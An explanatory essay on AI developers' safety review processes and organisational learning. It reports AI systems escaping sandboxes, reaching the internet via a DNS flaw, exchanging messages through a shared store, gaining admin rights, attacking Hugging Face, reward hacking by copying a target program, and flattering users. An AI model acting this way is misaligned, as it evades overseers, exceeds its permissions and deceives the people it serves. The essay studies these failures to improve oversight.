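# How AI developers organise routine safety review: sessions, calendars, committees and pauses

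## What safety review at an AI developer consists of

A safety review at an AI company is an organised examination of whether a model, or the way the company builds and uses it, is safe enough to continue with. It matters most at frontier developers, which train the most capable current models or ones close to them. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, are both frontier developers. Each has published a safety framework, which is a policy on which risks the company tests for and what it does when a model reaches set levels of capability.

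A safety review may be a round of tests before a launch, a report due every few months, or an inquiry into something that has already gone wrong. To judge how useful a review is, one has to know what triggers it, who the reviewers are, and what they can do about a bad finding. The dangers change over a model's lifetime, so it helps to look at the stages of that lifetime first.

### From training to later updates

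OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. Developers also keep updating models after release, which adds a fourth stage. OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) describes checks at five points, from a risk assessment before development begins to the maintenance of a model already in use.

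A model first learns to predict what comes next in a huge body of text (pre-training). Developers then shape its behaviour, partly through reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers and completed tasks. A model can do harm before anyone uses it, because it may run code and operate software while it learns. Developers therefore keep it in a sandbox, a computing environment closed off from the outside. On 20 September 2026 a model in training at OpenAI exploited a flaw in the set-up of DNS, the internet's address system, and gained limited access to the internet, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report on the November statement. Reviewers at this stage can look for holes in the sandbox, gaps in the monitoring, and rewards that encourage the wrong behaviour.

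Internal deployment is the use of a model by the developer's own staff and systems, often before any public release. IT之家 reported that OpenAI's employees can give a model at this stage access to the wider internet and to the company's Slack messages, code and internal infrastructure. The model may then bypass a security restriction or leak confidential data. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) described new kinds of failure, missed by the company's existing tests, in a model that it had trained for long tasks and given to a limited group of staff. The model's persistence made it useful but also gave it more chances to take unwanted actions.

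Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) raises the concern that a model used heavily inside the company could, over time, interfere with the training of its successors or with the evidence staff use to judge whether those successors are safe. A review that began only at public launch would come too late to prevent this interference.

Some users of a publicly released model will be malicious, so developers test before release whether it has reached any capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a model could add seriously to the risk of grave harm. One threshold in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is the ability to give a novice, meaning anyone with a basic relevant technical background, meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI treats a single round of these tests as a lower bound on what the model can do, since people may later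 find better ways to draw out its abilities. A reassuring result can therefore go out of date even if the model has not changed.

Safety review also covers updates to released models, which are easy to approve with little scrutiny because the underlying model has already passed. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, and made it sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The company began to withdraw the update three days later. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a news report from deeplearning.ai, some testers had sensed before the launch that the model was slightly "off". But OpenAI had told them to concentrate on tone and style, with no explicit instructions about sycophancy, and the update had done well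 in A/B tests, which compare users' reactions to two versions. By contrast, more than 100 outside testers had worked on versions of GPT-4o over several months before its first release, as OpenAI told the G7 process.

### What sets a review off

A review may happen because it is scheduled, because a model is about to move to its next stage, or because something has gone wrong. OpenAI provides for all three in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets Californian and European rules.

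A calendar review takes place at a fixed interval, whether or not anything has happened. OpenAI decides every six months whether to update the safety report on its most capable models, and it assesses the framework itself at least once every 12 months. It considers an update to the report unnecessary if the model's capabilities have not materially changed, if a more capable model will follow within a month, or if it judges the model similarly safe or safer under the European code. The six-monthly review therefore doesn't always require new tests. Anthropic publishes Risk Reports, which assess its models and safeguards, every three to six months.

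A release gate is a review that a model must pass before it moves to the next stage. OpenAI decides in advance which test scores would suggest that a model has reached a new threshold. A low score can help rule this out, but a high score does not prove it, so staff also weigh the results of expert red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave), outside evaluations and the quality of the tests before making an overall judgment. OpenAI publishes details in a system card, a document that a developer issues with a new model to describe its tests and safeguards.

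The third kind of review follows an incident or an alarm. At OpenAI, the alarm may come from automated monitoring, an employee, a user, a regulator or the press. A response team looks for the root cause, scope and damage, and may hold a retrospective "if needed", a decision left largely to whoever runs the response. A finding about a model's risks can also prompt a review. Anthropic has committed to publishing an analysis within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use could pose certain risks well beyond those it has already analysed publicly. The commitment covers high-stakes misalignment, where a model pursues aims its developer did not intend, and the automation of research.

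None of these triggers is enough alone. A dangerous change can come the week after a calendar review, and a gate covers only the steps where someone thought to put one. An incident inquiry begins only after the harm or near miss.

### What reviewers can do about a bad finding

The weakest power a review body can have is to advise. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from across the company, recommends safeguards for the most capable models. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI's main policy on severe risks, the company's leadership can approve or reject those recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions.

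Reviewers can delay work that needs their approval. At Anthropic, the Responsible Scaling Officer, a designated member of staff, approves relevant decisions on developing and deploying models. The officer and the chief executive together make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate and what follows from it. The board normally hears of the decision afterwards. But if Anthropic's case for going ahead rests largely on the argument that its models add relatively little to the danger other companies' models already pose, the Risk Report needs approval from both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that chooses some of the directors. A company can also choose to delay its own work. Anthropic put off the pre-training of new models by six weeks in 2026 and said the decision was independent of any security incident, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει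 όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report that draws on TechCrunch.

Stopping work is harder, because it is already running and people depend on it. Tarre (2026) reported in *OpenAI restores limited access after safety failures* that when OpenAI's staff encountered the long-running model's failures, the company cut off their access and restored it only in part. IT之家 reported that OpenAI has since built a "Control Room" that can halt further model output from research work within 35 seconds of a stop command. That speed is useful only if someone with the authority to give the command is willing to give it. The broadest use of this power is a stand-down, in which a unit or a whole organisation pauses normal work to examine safety. Unlike holding back one suspect model, a stand-down also stops people whose own work looks sound.

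### Who takes part

Technical teams do most of the safety review. At Anthropic, subject experts assess the risks and draft the report, and colleagues then check it for weak methods and missing evidence. A responsible executive oversees the technical teams. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that OpenAI advertised in December 2025 for a head of preparedness who would develop threat models (accounts of how a model could lead to severe harm), run capability tests, set risk thresholds and determine when a model needs more safeguards. That is a lot to put in one office, since the same person sets the thresholds and measures whether a model has reached them. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group does at least review and approve the threat models, according to the extracts in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models.

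Boards sit above the rest of the review process and usually become involved later. OpenAI's board has a Safety and Security Committee, and Anthropic's board receives quarterly updates on reports that staff may have broken the policy.

Outside reviewers are the most independent but usually have the least access. OpenAI has used them to test models, criticise its methods, and try models on real tasks from their own professions. In November 2026 it agreed to bring in assessors from Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, METR will examine alignment (whether a model behaves as its developer intends) and monitoring on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, while Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests.

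OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised such assessors "employee-like access" in September. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) shows that they got less. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the internal Slack. Apollo's assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who is not on an approved list. OpenAI answered that no standards yet exist for this work, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement. Von Arx's complaint is still serious, because employees know where the blind spots are and, for now, the company under review decides which of them an assessor may freely meet.

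The table puts the triggers, powers and participants together. Examples that name no company are illustrations.

| Part of a review | What it means | Plain example |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger: a date | The review falls due after a fixed time | OpenAI decides every six months whether to update a safety report |
| Trigger: a step in development | The model must pass before it moves on | Staff test a model's hacking ability before customers can use it |
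| Trigger: an event | An incident or alarm starts the review | Users complain that a chatbot has begun to flatter them |
| Power: to advise | Reviewers recommend, others decide | A committee asks for a stronger filter and management declines |
| Power: to delay | Work waits for the reviewer's approval | An executive withholds a signature and the launch slips a week |
| Power: to stop | Work already under way comes to a halt | OpenAI shuts its own staff out of a long-running model |
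| Participant: technical team | Runs the tests and drafts the findings | Biologists check whether a model could help a novice make a known pathogen |
| Participant: responsible executive | Answers for the framework | Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer checks a major contract against the policy |
| Participant: internal advisory group | Weighs the findings and recommends safeguards | Leaders of several departments meet over the test results |
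| Participant: board | Oversees what management decides | Directors ask why management rejected a recommendation |
| Participant: outside reviewer | Examines the developer's models or methods independently | Apollo Research assesses whether models could covertly work against their developer |

### How safety frameworks spread

Most of these arrangements are only a few years old. METR introduced the idea of a safety framework in 2023, and Anthropic published the first version of its policy on 19 September that year. OpenAI followed in December with its Preparedness Framework (OpenAI, 2025). At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish frameworks, and four more joined later. By December 2025 METR counted twelve published frameworks, of which nine contained conditions for halting deployment and eight for halting development. The European Union's duties for developers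 of general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, with a code of practice whose signatories define measurable tiers of risk. California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to write a framework, publish it and comply with it. In the text METR quotes from the Californian law, developers describe their own thresholds, so much still depends on what each company chooses to promise. Companies can also narrow their promises. Anthropic now separates what it will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says that it cannot commit to the recommendations unilaterally. It argues that if careful developers paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace of development.

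### Routine review and crisis response

Routine safety review has a mandate and a method before anything goes wrong, and it takes place whether or not anybody is worried. Crisis response, such as pulling a faulty update, starts from a particular harm and can stop once the company has contained that harm. Developers have, however, created many of their routines in response to crises.

In its post-mortem on the flattering GPT-4o, OpenAI concluded that it should test problems of behaviour and personality as it would any other safety risk, according to Constellation Research's *OpenAI delivers postmortem on GPT-4o's sycophancy* (2025). The failures of the long-running model also gave OpenAI material for new tests.

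A much larger case began in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents (models that act on their own over many steps) broke out of a cyber test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In August OpenAI said it was rewriting its safety rules and tightening sandboxes, network access and permissions, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). In September, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would amount to a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. OpenAI called that an "aspirational north star" and conceded that such cases would be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear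 power. By December it wanted companies across the industry to show that their safeguards are adequate each time a model is about to cross a set threshold. It left open who would enforce this, InfoCom reported.

Safety routines created in response to a crisis tend to fit that crisis. OpenAI announced tighter sandboxes and network controls on 18 August 2026. About a month later, on 20 September, a model reached the internet through a flaw in the DNS set-up. The company may or may not have finished the announced work by then, but it had not fixed that flaw.

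## Why organisations set time aside to examine themselves

Organisations commonly correct an error without changing the thinking that let it happen, though OpenAI's failure to fix the DNS flaw in time may have been bad luck. Chris Argyris, who studied organisations at Harvard, worked on this problem from the 1970s with the philosopher Donald Schön. Their work helps explain why a company needs review sessions even when its engineers fix faults every day.

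### Single-loop and double-loop learning

*Organizational Learning and Management Information Systems* (Argyris, 1982) argues that an organisation learns to the extent that it finds and corrects its errors. Argyris gives the example of a thermostat set to 68 degrees, which turns the heating on and off to keep the room at that temperature. This is single-loop learning, because the target stays the same. If the thermostat could also check whether 68 was the right setting, that would be double-loop learning. In an organisation, double-loop learning changes goals and assumptions as well as actions. Argyris thought that most learning in organisations was single-loop, including what they learned through quality control systems and even through audits of those systems.

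Suppose an AI developer tests before each release whether its model deletes files without permission. The limit is two deletions in 200 trial jobs, and a new model makes nine. Engineers find that it misreads one kind of instruction, so they train it on corrected examples and run the test again. The model makes one deletion and passes, and the developer releases it.

So far the developer has done only single-loop learning. The second loop begins when somebody asks whether release should depend on this test at all. The trial jobs may last ten minutes, while customers will leave the model running for days. The second score is also weaker evidence than the first, because the engineers trained the model on examples much like the test. Perhaps nobody remembers why the limit was two. The developer might then keep the test as a routine check and base the release decision on how the model behaves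 in long jobs inside the company.

OpenAI's response to the flattering GPT-4o update involved elements of both loops. Withdrawing the update was an example of the first. Deciding to test for personality problems the way it tests for other safety risks came closer to the second, because it changed the purpose of the review.

The second loop is open to abuse. A manager who just wants to ship can also ask whether a failed test should block a release. Anthropic changed its goals when it narrowed its promises, and whether that was learning or retreat depends on whether its argument about less careful rivals is right. Holding such discussions when no release depends on the answer is a sensible precaution.

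### Defensive routines

Argyris argued that double-loop learning is rare because the principles people say they follow differ from those that actually guide their actions. Most of the people he studied claimed to follow various principles but in practice tried to stay in control, win and suppress feelings, a pattern he called Model I. It works well enough for ordinary problems but fails when correcting a problem would embarrass somebody. People then fall back on defensive routines, habits that protect them from embarrassment or threat and so keep them from discussing the cause of the problem.

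In the file-deletion example, an executive may have approved five earlier releases based on the same test. If the test measured the wrong thing, those approvals were poorly supported too. The team can drop the question without anyone lying if its leader lists it under "future work".

Argyris found that organisations tend to correct errors that are already known and pose little threat to anyone. They may also correct a threatening error if hiding it would be more threatening. People hide other errors, and also hide the fact that they are hiding them. Argyris saw this at a large newspaper, where senior managers competed with one another and wanted a clearer structure and a tighter financial system to reduce the rivalry. He doubted that this would work but helped them get both. A year later some errors had gone, but the harder ones remained in the new system and were more difficult to deal with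 than before.

Senior managers also need figures they can compare across departments, and such figures leave out the details of individual cases. Subordinates who expect to be judged unfairly on them may withhold information or doctor it. At an AI developer, a board could see a passing score and never hear about the odd transcript that worried a tester.

The evidence for this comes largely from case studies. Argyris reported the same learning system in every organisation that he and Schön had studied, so there was no organisation without it to use as a comparison. He also offered no proven remedy, and said that the research needed for one had not yet been done.

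### Reflection during the work and after it

Schön's *The Reflective Practitioner* (1983) distinguishes reflection during action from reflection after it. An engineer who notices a model approaching a task in a strange way, and changes the monitoring on the spot, is reflecting during action. The engineer can still change the outcome but has little time and sees only part of the system. A team that reviews the logs later can compare several cases and invite other people, though by then the harm may have happened. When a model runs unattended for hours, there may be nobody present to reflect during the action, so more depends on automated monitoring and the later review.

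Michael West, a British work psychologist, applied the idea to groups in the 1990s and called it team reflexivity. He defined it as the extent to which team members openly discuss their objectives, strategies and ways of working, and then adapt them. By this definition, a team that talks frankly but changes nothing is not very reflexive. Later experiments on debriefs have tested whether such discussions improve a team's work.

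### Why review loses out to other work

An organisation that values reflection may still never get round to it. *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning* (March, 1991) gives a good explanation. It uses "exploitation" for refining what an organisation already does and "exploration" for searching for new possibilities. The returns from exploration are less certain, arrive later and are felt further from the people who did the work. Exploitation brings quick, clear rewards, so people do more of it and get better at it. An organisation can therefore become so good at an inferior method that it never properly tries a better one.

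March's argument also applies to safety review, though he was not writing about it. An engineer who spends a week making a training run cheaper can show the saving by the end of it. A colleague who spends the week looking for what the tests miss may find nothing, and if she does find something, the benefit is a harm that never happens. Rerunning familiar tests is also exploitation, so a developer can have a busy safety team that does very little exploration, which is the work that most needs protected time.

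March also built a simulation with 50 people, 30 facts about the world and an official "code" of beliefs, which starts blank. The people adopt the code's beliefs at one rate, and the code changes at another rate, *p*₂, to match the beliefs of people who are more accurate than it is. When most of these better-informed people disagree with the code on a fact, the chance that the code's belief about that fact stays unchanged in that round is (1 − *p*₂)ᵏ, where *k* is the number who disagree minus the number who agree. If eight disagree, five agree and *p*₂ is 0.5, then *k* is 3 and the chance is 12.5%.

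Over repeated runs of the model, the organisation learned most when the code learned quickly from people and people adopted the code slowly. The code can learn only from people who differ from it, and those differences disappear when people conform quickly. This is a toy model in which nobody observes reality directly, but it gives a reason to bring newcomers and outsiders into a review before they have absorbed the local view.

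A second model covers competition to finish first. Among *N* + 1 identical competitors, each has a 1/(*N* + 1) chance of winning. Against a single rival, a better average performance always helps and variability makes no difference. As the number of rivals grows, variability matters more, and in the limit the average becomes irrelevant. A developer racing against many others therefore has a reason to gamble. Careful, standardised work tends to make results more reliable, and March warned that this reliability can keep an organisation from finishing first.

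Safety review reduces a developer's chance of winning the race if it holds up bold projects that would have turned out well. Review that only stops disasters makes the developer less likely to finish last without affecting its chance of winning. The people in charge of the developer's effort to win will usually suspect that review is holding up good projects, which is a good reason not to let them decide alone how much time it gets.

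### Whether review can prevent accidents in complex systems

An organisation may examine itself honestly and still have an accident. Since the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, researchers have disagreed about how much self-examination can help in a complicated system.

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will have catastrophic accidents whatever their operators do. The parts of these systems affect one another in ways nobody foresaw (complex interactions), and one step follows another too fast for people to intervene (tight coupling). At Three Mile Island, a relief valve stuck open and the operators faced partly contradictory readings that their training had not prepared them for (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, 2026). Rae and Alexander, summarising Perrow in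 *Probative Blindness and False Assurance about Safety* (2017), write that people in that position form a wrong picture of the system and fit new information to it.

Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin, Karlene Roberts and their colleagues studied how nuclear plants, aircraft carriers and the power grid avoid accidents, and called them high-reliability organisations, as Dietterich (2018) relates in *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations*. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) draws on Roberts to argue that an organisation can sometimes stay safe with unreliable components if its people actively manage the components' limits. According to *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe described the habits of these organisations, including a preoccupation with failure, a reluctance to simplify and a commitment to resilience. Staff also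 practise improvising, and they give knowledge of the operation more weight than rank.

Perrow thinks an organisation has to trade central command, which keeps everyone's actions coordinated, against local freedom, which lets operators react quickly. But high-reliability researchers think it can avoid this trade-off by giving operators wide freedom and making sure they share the same goals, as *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) explains.

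In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan tested both theories against the safety record of American nuclear weapons and judged that Perrow's fitted better. No weapon had ever detonated by accident, which seemed to support the high-reliability school, but Sagan found a series of close calls and officials who had reasons to play them down.

The high-reliability school holds that review can prevent most accidents if it is continuous and draws on the people closest to the work. Perrow would expect review to catch faults in single parts but miss some of the ways faults combine. Sagan's work adds that self-interest will distort what an organisation learns, even from the near misses it notices. These claims are hard to test. The high-reliability researchers picked organisations with good records, so they can't show that the organisations' habits caused those records.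 Perrow didn't say when accidents would happen, so a decade without one doesn't refute him. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* takes a middle position, in which good habits limit an organisation's gradual decline but an unlikely event can still turn that decline into an accident.

Barkett and colleagues note that the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 escaped by chaining several exploits together. Perrow had this kind of combination of weaknesses in mind. Tight coupling, though, is partly a choice in AI development. A reactor core keeps producing heat after the operators shut it down, whereas a training run can stop and later resume from a saved copy. If Perrow is right, reviewers will do the most good before a run begins, when they can still ask for fewer connections to other systems and more points at which to stop.

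### What a useful review needs

If March is right, a review needs time that project managers can't take back when a deadline slips. Without that protection, work with quicker returns will keep displacing the review, even though nobody has decided that safety matters less.

Reviewers also need permission to question goals. According to Argyris (1977), in *Double loop learning in organizations*, double-loop learning requires that people can challenge assumptions, norms and objectives, and have opposing ideas to compare. At an AI developer, this would mean that a junior tester could ask in a review meeting whether the launch date is reasonable without suffering for it.

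Some of the participants should come from outside the team. March's simulation supports this, as does Argyris's observation that quality-control units develop the same troubles as the units they check. A colleague from another department may notice one team's blind spot, but an assumption that the whole company shares calls for someone from outside the company. Outsiders know less about the work, so they depend on access, which Sydney Von Arx found lacking in OpenAI's arrangement with its assessors.

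A finding has to reach someone who can act on it. Barkett and colleagues recommend that staff submit safety objections in writing, receive written answers, and have a way to escalate objections that is separate from the managers under pressure to ship. They also propose a "pre-mortem" before deployment, in which staff write out a plausible chain of decisions that could end in failure.

These requirements can conflict. People may speak less freely in front of outsiders, or when a written record goes to the board. A developer might do better to let the team talk in private first, then record only the findings and who must respond to them.

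### The objection that review becomes ritual

A company can meet all of these requirements on paper and be no safer. In *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977), the sociologists Meyer and Rowan argued that organisations adopt many departments, programmes and procedures because the law, public opinion or professional custom expects them to. These bring legitimacy whether or not they help with the work. But following them strictly often reduces efficiency, so organisations let daily work differ from the official structure, which Meyer and Rowan called decoupling. Inspection becomes lax, and everyone assumes that everyone else is acting in good faith. Safety was one of their examples of an issue that leads organisations to add programmes.

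Michael Power, a professor of accounting, argued in *The Audit Society* (1997) that auditors often check whether an organisation has a system of controls, which is easier than checking the work itself, and that their reports reassure people about work that may not deserve it.

Rae and Provan (2019), in *Safety work versus the safety of work*, distinguish safety work, meaning activities done in the name of safety, from the actual prevention of injury. Prevention is extremely difficult to measure, so evidence of the activities takes its place. They regard safety work as mainly a performance, though one that may also make people safer. Provan, Rae and Dekker (2019), in *An ethnography of the safety professional's dilemma*, found that safety professionals often couldn't say what a given task was meant to achieve, and that line managers' objectives took priority over their advice.

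AI developers have strong reasons to make a show of safety. Regulators, customers and the public all want signs of it, and publishing a framework is easier than showing that a catastrophe was prevented. Barkett and colleagues argue that a developer could comply fully with every safety process and still drift towards disaster.

Rae and Provan answer part of the objection themselves. They say safety work may help people make sense of an uncertain situation, and that an organisation that did none couldn't convince others it was doing enough, so it couldn't pursue its main business. This is a good reason for a company to keep the ritual, but it does little to reassure the public. Rae and Alexander give a better reply, which is that people trying to demonstrate that a system is safe sometimes find faults in it, as when an attempt at a formal proof exposes a bug.

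A safety review is empty, or shows "probative blindness", if it gives people more confidence in safety than its discoveries about real problems justify. Before the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986, for example, NASA put great effort into safety but was very reluctant to believe that it had real problems. The term applies to a particular use of a method, by particular people at a particular time, so one empty review doesn't mean the method is useless.

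Part of their definition is too broad, because it covers any review that leaves the organisation's beliefs unchanged, and a sound review of a safe system would do that too. A better test is to ask in advance which result would delay the release. If nobody can name one, the review is a ritual. A developer could also plant a known fault in a model and see whether the reviewers find it. The objection is therefore a much better argument for testing reviews than for giving them up.

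### Arnold on AI developers

Raymond Arnold (2023) applied this literature to AI companies in an online forum post, *"Carefully Bootstrapped Alignment" is organizationally hard*. Arnold examines a common plan for building advanced AI safely, in which a developer uses a weaker model to help align a stronger one, increases its power in steps, and stops if the next step looks too dangerous. Arnold sets aside the technical difficulties and asks whether a company could really stop.

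He sees several obstacles. Employees who don't believe in the danger will go through the motions of safety procedures or find ways around them, and some procedures are bad enough to deserve this. People can easily miss signs that it is time to stop when stopping would upset a major plan. During an indefinite pause, managers have to find work for idle staff while trying to think about the dangerous model. Staff who don't know the plan may fear for their jobs, which makes managers put off even talking about it. Researchers can also leave and continue the work elsewhere. He concludes that everyone with power over the project, including its leading engineers, must treat being ready to stop as one of their main jobs.

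Arnold acknowledges that his evidence is thin. He relies on a report from Genesis Health System, which serves five hospitals in Iowa, to show how long a change of culture takes. The report showed a fall in serious safety events over eight years, but he did not know how it defined such an event and wasn't sure he believed the figures. His claim that staff in biology laboratories do the least safety work they can, and that their leaders argue for the lowest risk category, comes from a conversation with one former worker. He thinks reliability must be among a developer's top three priorities, but admits that he may not be able to persuade anyone who thinks the top seven is enough.

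Even so, the obstacles he lists are the ones one would expect from Argyris and March, and the plan is still in use. *Why would AI companies use human level AI to do alignment*, a forum post, describes versions of it as central to the safety plans of Google DeepMind and Anthropic, but its author doubts that companies will spend the necessary resources when the time comes. Arnold also worried about time. He compared the eight years at Genesis with an estimate by DeepMind's Shane Legg, who gave even odds of artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people across most intellectual work) by 2030. Hospitals also have clearer feedback than AI developers, since staff can usually see when they have harmed a patient. If a similar change takes a developer nearly as long, it has to begin well before the company has a model dangerous enough to justify a pause.

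## Review sessions after incidents and during ordinary work

A developer that wants its staff to be ready to stop can start with short meetings at the end of ordinary pieces of work. The best-known kind is the after-action review, which the US Army developed for its training exercises in the 1970s. It is a structured discussion of what people meant to happen, what happened, why, and what to change.

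### How an after-action review works

In *A Leader's Guide to After-Action Reviews* (1993), the US Army recommends that everyone who took part in an event attend its review if possible, because nobody sees the whole event. A facilitator asks the questions and keeps senior people from turning the meeting into a lecture.

Suppose an AI developer runs a coding test that is intended to be offline, and an agent opens a web page during it. The review should include the engineer who built the test environment, the researcher who ran the test, whoever answered the alarm, and somebody from security. They start by saying what each of them meant to happen, because the engineer may have meant "no internet" while the researcher meant "no internet except for downloading software". Next they work out from the logs what did happen. They do this before anyone proposes a cause, since people who have settled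 on a cause tend to notice the events that fit it. Then they ask why the result differed from the plan, and what to keep or change.

Someone writes down the answers, including any disagreements the group couldn't resolve. Each action gets one owner and a deadline, as in "Maria turns on monitoring for offline tests by Friday, and no test restarts before then." An action with neither, such as "Improve monitoring", will probably never get done. Some weeks later, one of Maria's colleagues should try to open a web page from inside the test to see whether anyone gets an alarm.

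Organisations often don't check whether a review has changed how people work. Darling, Parry and Moore (2005), in *Learning in the Thick of It*, described an army regiment that plays the enemy in training exercises and treats a lesson as learned only once it has changed what people do. They found that companies that copied the army's method often reduced it to a meeting or a report. Hospitals have a similar problem with their investigations of serious errors. Kellogg and colleagues (2017), in *Our Current Approach to Root Cause Analysis*, looked at eight years of these investigations at an American academic medical centre. The most common remedies included more training and reminders of existing policy, and the same types of event kept recurring.

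### Post-mortems and pre-mortems

Software companies have their own version, the blameless post-mortem, which is built around a written document. *Site Reliability Engineering* (2016) describes how Google does it. Engineers decide in advance which events require a post-mortem, such as data loss or a monitoring failure, so that nobody has to argue for one after an incident. The document records what happened, its effects, its causes and the follow-up work, and senior engineers review the draft. Everyone assumes that the people involved meant well and acted sensibly on what they knew. An engineer who typed the wrong command can then say so, and the group can ask why the system accepted it.

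Blameless review suits accidental errors better than deliberate choices. If an executive knowingly accepted a risk to meet a launch date, a blameless document may describe that choice as a "process gap" for which nobody is responsible. A review can avoid punishing people and still record who made a decision and what they knew at the time.

A pre-mortem takes place before the work starts. The psychologist Gary Klein set out the steps in *Performing a Project Premortem* (2007). The leader tells the team to imagine that the project has failed badly, and everyone spends a few minutes writing down reasons for the failure. They take turns reading out one reason each until the list is complete. The team then revises the plan. Because the task is to criticise the plan, a junior member who finds a flaw looks competent rather than disloyal.

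The evidence for pre-mortems is weaker than their popularity suggests. Klein claimed that imagining an event has already happened makes people 30% better at identifying the reasons for it, citing an experiment in *Back to the Future* (Mitchell, Russo and Pennington, 1989). But *Back to the Future* examined the number and type of explanations people gave, not whether they were right. In a later experiment by Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010), people who assessed a plan for a flu epidemic lost more confidence in it after a pre-mortem than after an ordinary critique. That is useful for teams that are overconfident, as they often are close to a launch.

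### How well debriefs work

Researchers have tested after-action reviews, often called debriefs, much more thoroughly. *Do Team and Individual Debriefs Enhance Performance?* (Tannenbaum and Cerasoli, 2013) combined results from 46 samples with 2,136 participants. People who held debriefs outperformed the comparison groups by *d* = 0.67, where *d* is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual results vary. If results follow a bell curve, the average team with a debrief does better than about 75% of teams without one. Tannenbaum and Cerasoli describe this as an improvement of about 25%, which seems to mean moving from the 50th percentile to the 75th rather than producing a quarter more output. The effect was similar for teams and individuals, and for simulations and real work.

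*A Meta-Analysis of the Effectiveness of the After-Action Review* (Keiser and Arthur, 2021) covered 61 studies with 915 teams and 3,499 individuals and found a slightly larger effect, *d* = 0.79. The two analyses draw on much of the same research, so the second is only partly independent evidence. Still, these are large effects for a meeting that requires few resources.

The subject of the meeting also matters. In *After-Event Reviews*, Ellis and Davidi (2005) describe a field experiment with soldiers doing a series of navigation exercises. After each day of training, one group reviewed only its failures, while the other reviewed its successes as well. The second group improved significantly more. At the start, both groups had a richer understanding of their failures than of their successes, presumably because people seldom ask why something went right.

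AI developers have a particular reason to review successful runs, because a model can succeed by cheating and a review of failed runs alone would miss it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI found an agent told to recreate a program had exploited a flaw to reach the original, copied it and received a reward for completing the task.

None of this research shows that debriefs prevent disasters. The studies mostly measured how well people did on a task soon after the review, often in training, where they could try again and see their score. Severe failures are rare, and the next one may look nothing like the last. Their rarity also makes them very hard to study. If one test run in 1,000 ended in a serious escape and debriefs halved that rate, a researcher would need about 47,000 runs with debriefs and as many without to meet the usual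 statistical standards (a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the effect).

A developer can more reasonably expect debriefs to help with the small events that come before a severe one, because these happen often enough for people to practise on and resemble the tasks in the experiments. This assumes that handling small events well helps prevent the severe failure, which I think is fair where they share a cause.

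### Why candour decides what a session finds

A review can only examine what people are willing to report. In the 1990s, Amy Edmondson, who studies organisations at Harvard, compared medication errors in eight hospital units. She expected the better-led teams to make fewer errors, but *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (1996) reported that they had higher rates of detected errors. She attributed this to nurses in those units being more willing to talk about mistakes, while nurses elsewhere hid them for fear of the consequences.

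Eight units is a very small sample, and a correlation can't rule out other explanations. Edmondson's later study, *Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams* (1999), covered 51 teams at a manufacturing company. She defined psychological safety as a shared belief that the team is safe for interpersonal risk-taking, such as admitting an error or questioning the boss. Teams with more psychological safety did more to learn from their work, and this learning was associated with better performance.

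A manager therefore can't treat a fall in reported incidents as good news without knowing how willing people are to report them. The same is true of a review session in which nobody raises anything awkward, since Argyris's defensive routines would also produce that result.

### The warnings before the Hugging Face attack

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, after two months of warnings. On 12 May, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, published that August, an agent in training couldn't find a file it needed for its task. It left a note in an internal software store that many agents shared, asking the others for the file. OpenAI had meant these agents to work separately, but others found the note and began using the store as a message board. By 26 May, agents had also found a way to reach the internet through the store.

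Around that time, an internal team saw an agent using the board and agents going online without permission. This information didn't reach the people who later led the response.

On 26 June agents gained administrator rights over the store. The next day a security tool flagged suspicious activity in the research network. Responders traced it to agents in a hacking test and found that they were using the store to exchange messages and move through the network. The staff on call advised that stopping the test "was not required".

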